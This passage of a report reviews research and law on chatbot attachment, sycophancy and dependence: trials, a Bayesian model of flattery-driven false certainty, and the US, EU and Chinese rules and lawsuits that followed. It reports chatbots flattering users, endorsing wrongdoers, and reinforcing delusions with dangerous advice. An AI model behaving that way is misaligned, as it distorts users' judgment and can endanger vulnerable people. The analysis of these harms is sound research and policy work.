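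OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the other large trial of attachment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

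The first report of the results suggested that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. That comparison is risky because a pleasant voice may make people talk for longer, in which case comparing only people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in.

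Nobody was assigned to heavy use, so this last finding does not prove that heavy use causes harm, though it is often quoted as proof. Someone whose marriage is failing might talk to ChatGPT for hours because she is already lonely. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants on average ended the month less lonely but also saw less of other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not complete the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

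The monthly trials and the Canadian one seem to conflict partly because they compared chatbot use with different things.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student; a one-sentence journal | No better than the journal |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 who finished | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
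| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, plus 1,506 who used the AI once | 4 weeks | Colder chatbots; a single conversation | No discernible benefit |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | Worse |

Only the French trial compared a month of daily conversations with carrying on as usual, so it is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to start confiding in a chatbot, despite the doubt about rumination. None of the four supports the idea that regular use makes people in general less lonely. Particular groups may still benefit, such as housebound people, many of whom have no fellow student to text. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

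Studies that follow people's own choices over longer periods suggest that loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other. One in *Psychological Science* surveyed more than 2,000 adults every three months for a year, and 404 Media reports that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. According to Hedrih (2026), loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

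*Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes an indirect route to harm, in which sustained companionship with a chatbot is associated with less human contact, and less human contact with lower wellbeing. Yet among people who kept using their chatbots, the study found no direct link between how intensely they used them at first and their later wellbeing (the coefficient was practically zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.11). If the indirect route is real, whether the chatbot replaces people would matter much more than how fond someone is of it. Whether it replaces people is also what separates emotional reliance from ordinary attachment.

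### How many people are heavily attached

An average can hide a small group of users who fare badly. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional content in the conversations of roughly 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these users, most rarely or never showed most of the signs, such as affectionate language or dependence on the model for support. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, some users' conversations became more emotional and others' less so.

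The trials were poorly suited to studying the heaviest users. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, each condition had about 109 participants, so the heaviest tenth of users in a condition was about eleven people. Across the whole trial, the heaviest users reported more dependence and less contact with others, but the trial provided little evidence about whether a particular voice or topic made things worse for them.

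OpenAI tried to count this group in October 2025 and estimated it at 0.15% of weekly users. That is 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had reported three weeks earlier.

Besides the false alarms already described, the detector may miss real cases, which would make the estimate too low. If p is the true share of attached users, s the share of them that the detector finds, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

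share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

OpenAI published the share of users its detector flagged as attached, 0.15%, but not how many attached users the detector misses or how many others it wrongly flags. If it finds 80% of attached users and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people, and most of the flags are false alarms. If it makes no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. Either case would produce the published figure, so a quoted "million attached users" could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

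Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* counted conversations instead of users. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in those about relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which complicates the argument from choice. As with OpenAI's estimate, the researchers relied on the text of the conversations and could not check whether users were harmed afterwards.

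### Flattery and quarrels

The experiments on flattery are easier to interpret, because the researchers decided who received it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The prompts were general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

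The widely quoted result that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" probably refers to a difference of about 49 percentage points, which is a larger gap than a 49% relative increase. The figure appears to be the average of three results (48%, 51% and 47%), and the 51% cannot be a relative increase because the human rate it is measured against was zero. However, that rate was zero because the researchers selected posts whose writers were clearly in the wrong, which people asking for advice usually are not.

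Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

| Outcome, on a 7-point scale | Imagined disputes | Their own dispute |
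|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.55 to 2.07 points higher | 1.03 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.04 to 1.34 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Likelihood of returning to the same adviser | 0.83 to 0.96 points higher | 0.61 points higher |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it, but they were still considerable for one conversation. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made little difference to people's judgments. People trusted the adviser more when they believed it was human, but flattery swayed them about equally either way. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

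The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. "Dependence" in the title is also too strong a word for people saying, after a single session, that they would use the chatbot again. The experiments show that flattery changes what people intend to do about a quarrel, but they didn't measure whether anyone later apologised or whether any friendships ended.

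This is still the most relevant evidence for the café conversation. A reply suggesting that the friend is envious would probably make the woman surer of herself, less inclined to meet on Saturday, and fonder of the chatbot.

### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery from chatbots affected people much the same whatever their personality, age or experience with AI. This casts doubt on the common reassurance that chatbots mislead only people who are already ill or gullible. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flattery could mislead even someone who reasons without error.

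Their imaginary user follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Their own example is about vaccines, but the café works as well. Suppose the café would in fact fail, and the woman starts out thinking success and failure equally likely. In each round of the conversation:

1. She says what she thinks will happen. The surer she is of success, the more often she says it.
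2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Because the café would fail, each fact has a 40% chance of favouring it (a busy rival nearby, say) and a 60% chance of counting against it.
3. The chatbot tells her one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports what she has just said, and may invent it.
4. She revises her belief.

Each fact would have a 60% chance of favouring the café if it were going to succeed, and a 40% chance if it were going to fail. Hearing a favourable fact therefore multiplies her estimate of the odds of success by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and hearing an unfavourable one divides it by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe if she became 99% sure of the false belief, which means odds of 99 to 1. This takes twelve more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

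The chance that the next fact favours the café depends on the chatbot. These figures follow from the settings above, for a chatbot that flatters in every reply.

| Chatbot | She has just said the café will succeed | She has just said it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Flatters, using only true facts | 64% | 16% |
| Flatters, and may invent facts | 100% | 0% |

With the impartial chatbot, the evidence pulls her back toward the truth, and she reaches false certainty less than 1% of the time. The truthful flatterer tells her nothing false, but her optimism brings more good news, which makes her more optimistic. The 64% is the chance that at least one of two facts is favourable, or 1 − 0.6².

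Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of flattery. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, half of the simulated users became certain of a false belief. Even flattery in 10% of replies significantly raised the rate of false certainty. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

They then gave the user a correct understanding of how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, but left her unsure how often it flattered. This helped a good deal. She noticed when the chatbot flattered in most of its replies, and discounted what it told her. But when it flattered in 10% to 50% of them, it still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did. Warned users did worse when the chatbot selected truths than when it invented claims, probably because selection is harder to spot.

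The model disproves the claim that only bad reasoning makes people vulnerable, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally at risk. The user in the model reasons perfectly but learns about the world only from the chatbot. A friend who doubts her plan, or a bank that refuses her a loan, would give her evidence the chatbot had not selected. Starting with more confidence in the truth also lowers the risk. Vulnerability in the model therefore depends on a person's circumstances rather than their character, and an isolated user is in more danger however clever she is. This is a reason to worry about the combination of flattery and isolation, which studies of either one mostly miss.

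### What is known about crises

Mental health crises get the most public discussion of these harms, but the evidence of how often they occur is the weakest. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas, with serious cases linked to at least 14 deaths. One man, Eugene Torres, had no history of mental illness but came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but continued.

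Such cases show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion and give dangerous advice, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar people used chatbots without harm or would have become ill without one. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. These figures give OpenAI a good reason to make sure ChatGPT answers such users well, but they don't measure how many people it has made ill, because many of them may have been ill before they used it.

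People on both sides often use evidence about one of these harms to argue about another. A death is not evidence that companions make the average user lonelier, and a trial can find no harm to the average user even when some users are in danger. The case for treating flattery as harmful is the strongest of the three, because experiments show that it changes ordinary people's judgment after one conversation, though nobody has followed the effect for long. Experiments on dependence show that a friendlier manner slightly increases attachment, and the largest trial suggests that daily personal conversations make people slightly worse off. No experiment has yet shown that a chatbot makes people fully dependent, meaning that it displaces their friends or obligations and they cannot easily stop using it.

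The people who object to calling attachment a hazard are therefore partly right. Being fond of a chatbot has not been shown to harm anyone, and a company that discourages it in every user will annoy many who are fine. But the people who make this objection assume that users can judge well how a chatbot affects them. The French participants enjoyed conversations that seem to have left them lonelier, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise.

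## What the safety label changes in law

Calling chatbot flattery and dependence safety problems has helped bring them into law. Since 2025, US states and the European Commission have dealt with these harms mainly as child safety problems, and state attorneys general have sued over them under consumer protection law. Because most of the new rules protect children, legislators have mostly avoided the question of whether adults can judge how a chatbot affects them. The statutes on catastrophic risk from frontier models don't cover these harms, and they have different definitions and different officials in charge.

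### Two California laws of 2025

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophes, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which deals with companion chatbots.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

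Suicides that followed separate conversations with a chatbot would almost certainly not meet this definition, even if there were hundreds, because each would be a separate incident and encouraging someone to die isn't clearly one of the listed acts. The law also treats deception narrowly. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't have to report a model for deceiving a user.

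California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", partly by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can qualify, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company advertises it. The law sets no minimum company size, so it also covers a small company that rents another company's model.

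| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California |
| Main harms | Mass casualties or vast property damage | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors; mistaking a chatbot for a person |
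| Main duties | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if people could be misled; maintain a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
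| Who enforces | The attorney general, through civil penalties | Anyone injured by a violation, through a lawsuit |

The entry on SB 53's enforcement comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). SB 243 is stronger than SB 53 in one way, because an injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for an official to act. But it has no rule about flattery or dependence, and the relationship between user and chatbot appears only in its definition of the product.

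### Twelve states by September 2026

New York had passed a similar law earlier in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025). In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve states with such laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027.

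All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors, which generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that keep children talking, and emotional manipulation and dependency. As an example of emotional manipulation and dependency, Tobey and colleagues describe a chatbot that discourages a child from seeking help from adults. A company can test for that specific act, but a child could become very attached to a chatbot that never did it.

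The laws differ more in what a company must know. Most of the duties toward minors apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, though in Georgia the effort need only be proportionate to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors any companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions, so compliance depends more on the decision to offer the product at all.

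Few of these laws draw on clinical knowledge. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's law and California's SB 243 both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring such thoughts. Tobey and colleagues say that only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer to clinical practice, even indirectly, but this omits SB 243.

### California's second attempt

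Within two months, California and New York had both gone further. California had nearly done so in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill against companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm children, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (GovBuddy, *AB 1064*, 2026). A ballot measure proposed in January 2026, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have prohibited manipulative design that creates emotional dependence in minors.

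The legislature then took up the subject in SB 1119. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of business groups, called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the legislative record kept by CalMatters (2026), earlier drafts imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and expressly allowed families to seek punitive damages. The final law omits both provisions. It requires independent audits every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots, but companies earning under $500 million a year are exempt from the audits until 2032.

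Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The harms it must consider include severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". That standard may exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer, although concern for vulnerable users is one of the main reasons for regulating attachment.

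The law's list of specific behaviours is more useful for such children. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from, among other things:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery "that is disproportionate to the context".

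Default settings also switch off notifications, limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

The final text seems to leave a gap in SB 243's duties toward known minors, which include the three-hour reminder. It deletes those duties and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the duties would end six months before their replacements begin. SB 243's suicide protocol would remain in force throughout.

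OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), the lawyer Kandi Parsons offered a commercial explanation for such support: companies that pay for protections generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. A company could have this motive and also sincerely want to protect children. The commercial explanation also fits the final law's confidentiality rules, under which companies publish only a high-level summary of each audit.

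### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. One of them is any design feature that can "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law therefore classifies flattery by AI companions as unsafe for minors, although researchers still disagree about whether flattery is a safety problem.

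Several of the other features concern simulated emotion. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with them. It may not present anything as its own opinion, even if asked. It may not ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings, or use personal information the child revealed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The law also covers sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, and advice to keep conversations secret or withdraw from other people.

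The rule on flattery became stricter as the bill progressed. An earlier version printed by the New York State Senate barred chatbots from putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. The final law restricts flattery whether or not it conflicts with safety. But legislators dropped a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me", which would have made many ordinary sentences unlawful.

The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill applied to every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final law keeps that broad definition and still covers ChatGPT and Claude, but it exempts customer service, technical help and research tools that cannot discuss anything else, as well as systems for a business's internal use.

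A company may provide the twelve features only to users whose ages it has checked and whom it does not know to be minors, so it cannot avoid the law by not asking how old its users are. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said the law's broad or undefined terms raised the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

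Flattery is hard to identify from a chatbot's words alone. Telling a fourteen-year-old that an essay is excellent is accurate praise if the essay is good but flattery if it is poor. In California, a regulator would ask whether the praise was out of proportion to the essay. New York's law provides no test, so the attorney general or a court will have to supply one.

### The European proposal and a Chinese draft

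The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would regulate a chatbot's effect more directly than New York does. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), Article 14 would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. It would cover general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. Companies would have to assess the risks before release and, except for the smallest firms, monitor them afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text before it becomes law.

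Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already forbids AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator must show the manipulation or exploitation, its effect on behaviour, and the actual or likely harm. Under the KIDS Act, by contrast, it would be enough to show that a design was likely to make children dependent, even if no child had yet suffered.

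However, the KIDS Act would protect only minors, while the AI Act's rule protects people of any age, so an adult whom a chatbot gradually isolates would still have to rely on Article 5. The EU's voluntary code of practice would rarely help her either, since it mainly addresses large-scale manipulation.

Roeingh's main doubt about the proposal is whether a company can tell when attachment will become dependency. A child may confide in a chatbot every evening without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training is one source of a chatbot's agreeable manner.

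In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that covered adults as well as children. The draft required companies to look for signs of dependence or extreme emotion and intervene when they found them, and to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies could detect these signs only by analysing what users confide, so protecting users from dependence would mean some loss of privacy.

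### Lawsuits and investigations under existing law

Families and officials are already taking legal action without these statutes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued an important early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. She allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims that its design was defective. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

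No jury ever decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits involving minors early in 2026 (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). In October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants to compete with its other creditors, so families with later claims may recover little from Character.AI, even with a strong case.

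Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company had designed GPT-4o in ways that fostered psychological dependence and that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his death. The case influenced legislation beyond California. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law in the state assembly, cited Raine's death as a reason to regulate chatbot developers.

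The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to enforcement but does not itself require any company to change its product.

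In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They warned that such outputs might already break state law, and asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. They were treating sycophancy, a term from alignment research, as a possible consumer protection violation. The letter was only a warning, so refusing its requests would not in itself break the law.

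On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight separate state courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lacked, but acknowledged that no system was perfect.

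The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). They have some reason for confidence, because Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia sued in September, and the company faces dozens of private lawsuits.

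The eight lawsuits suggest that the safety label can expose companies to legal claims, even if it also protects them. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead their customers, so a court can examine a company's claim that its product is safe. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, relied on this when she said, "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". SB 53 also forbids materially false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and a company's plans for managing it. A misleading claim about emotional reliance would fall under the older, more general consumer protection law.

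### Congress and federal override

Congress could replace all the state laws with a single national rule, or cancel them without providing one. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. A year later, ABC News reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

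Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. It also called for a proposed federal law that would override, or preempt, many of those laws but leave lawful state protections for child safety in place. The order does not bind Congress, which could still override those protections. Even so, a state that regulates chatbots in the name of child safety runs less political risk than one that regulates frontier models or AI companions for adults.

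Recent laws and lawsuits also show the safety label's political advantage. The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, while the governors who signed the California and New York laws are Democrats. Few other parts of AI policy have attracted this kind of bipartisan support.

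### One message under eight sets of rules

An invented example shows how differently these rules work. On Monday, a fifteen-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot that nobody at school likes her. On Tuesday, she opens a new conversation and the chatbot writes, "I missed you. I kept thinking about what you said about school." The table assumes that each rule is in force where she lives, the company knows her age, and her parents have not changed any settings.

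| Rule | Recalling what she said | "I missed you" | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing, since no duty applies |
| SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed, if the company has told her that the chatbot is AI | A breach of another duty, such as a missing disclosure, and an injury from it |
| SB 1119, from July 2027 | Switched off unless a parent allows it | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Unreasonable measures, plus actual harm if the family sues |
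| New York S9051-B, from January 2027 | Unlawful | Unlawful, because it suggests emotion and a relationship | That the chatbot's design produced such a message |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Unlawful, unless necessary for safety | Unlawful if the design is likely to create dependency | Likely dependency, for the second sentence |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Manipulation or exploitation, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |
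| State consumer protection law | No specific rule | No specific rule | A deceptive or unfair business practice |
| Product liability | No specific rule | No specific rule | A defective design that caused an injury |

Only New York clearly forbids both parts of the message regardless of their effect on the girl. At the other extreme, her family could win a product liability case only after she had been harmed.

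Suppose a child tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die. A careful chatbot should remember this on Tuesday. California's law and the European proposal both allow a chatbot to use earlier information for a child's safety. New York's law has no such exception, even though it specifically covers information about mental health. The state's attorney general can write rules for applying the law, which might address the problem, but a cautious company could decide that its chatbot must forget what the child said.

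Most of these rules would not apply to the woman with the café plan. New York would let the chatbot flatter her once the company had checked her age, and California would require the company to provide little more than a disclosure and a suicide protocol. Even if she were a child, her friend could not sue under SB 1119, because only the child, or a parent acting for her, can sue over the harm.

### Proof, privacy and free speech

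Rules about a chatbot's design don't require proof that the chatbot made someone dependent, which researchers have struggled to establish. In New York, the attorney general needs only to examine the product and its messages. But such a law also forbids harmless messages. A regulator applying the KIDS Act could ignore a harmless message but would need evidence about likely dependency, and there is little so far about children. The trials of attachment described earlier studied adults, including first-semester university students. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of SB 1119 acknowledged that the full effects of turning to AI for human connection, especially on children, were unknown.

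The restrictions on memory show the risk of regulating before the evidence is clear. All three of the new measures limit what a chatbot may remember about a minor, partly because a chatbot seems more like a friend when it remembers what someone has confided. But memory made no difference to a chatbot's appeal in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of adults. Memory may matter more to children, or over longer periods. Limiting it also protects privacy, which is a good reason for the rule whether or not memory increases attachment.

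A family suing under SB 1119 has a harder task than New York's attorney general. If the harm is emotional, the child must have suffered "serious emotional distress". A teenager who has replaced all her friends with a chatbot and feels content would probably have no case, although she may be the clearest example of emotional reliance. California's public prosecutors don't have to prove this distress. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company's chatbot flattered 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million for negligent violations or $150 million for intentional ones. In New York it would be $250 million if each child counted as one violation, and far more if each message did.

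Protecting children also affects adults, because a company must find out which of its users are children. In New York from January 2027, the woman with the café plan would have to pass an age check before a chatbot could lawfully remember a personal detail from the previous day. The law tries to limit the intrusion. Until New York has more detailed rules on age checks, companies must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

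Alternatively, California lets companies treat every user as a child. This protects privacy but restricts adults. A company that did this could not lift the two-hour daily limit for the woman unless it actually knew she was an adult.

The statute does not always require a company to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher reports that it does. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company may instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, and it should not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. But once a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable. This compromise matters to teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of someone at home.

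Free speech may be the largest obstacle in the United States. Parsons expects advocacy groups to challenge laws stricter than California's if they come close to infringing the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. New York's ban on chatbot opinions looks especially vulnerable. If a sixteen-year-old asked which of two poems is better, a chatbot could lawfully analyze them but could not answer "I prefer the second". The state would have to explain how that answer endangers her. The ban on encouraging children to isolate themselves would be easier to defend because the danger is much clearer.

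A court could strike down the ban on opinions and leave the rest of New York's law in place, because the statute has a severability clause. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. The Florida judge in *Garcia* left that question open, and the case settled before a higher court could rule on it.

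## What the label changes in research funding

Since late 2025, AI companies have announced several grant programmes for research on chatbots and their users' wellbeing, usually as part of their safety work. Money from other sources is harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute has paid for a study of companion apps, but a $40 million charitable call for AI safety research in 2025 did not mention companionship or dependence. No public dataset separates out spending on research into flattery, companionship or dependence, so nobody can infer a trend from these announcements.

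### How money helped build the AI safety field

A label can matter a great deal to funding because donors helped create the AI safety field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people worried about catastrophic AI became an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Four practices sustained it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into related causes through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived.

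Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads about superintelligence, finds the forums, decides to spend her career on AI risk, and takes a job building language models. By then, most of the people who advise her agree about which problems matter.

Funders support these steps openly. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offers money for training, mentoring, events and groups as "capacity-building", according to its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. It also awarded $225,000 in its 2023 essay contest on AI, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still directed newcomers to two mentoring programmes, MATS and SPAR, and to a short list of funders that included Coefficient Giving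 and the UK institute.

If these funders counted emotional dependence as AI safety, a student who wanted to study it could find a mentor, a stipend and later a job. But research on dependence might also take on the AI safety field's weaknesses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a warning from Ahmed and colleagues about "monoculture", in which a close-knit group stops hearing outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths. Losing those strengths would seriously harm research on dependence, because much of the expertise is in university departments of psychology and human-computer interaction.

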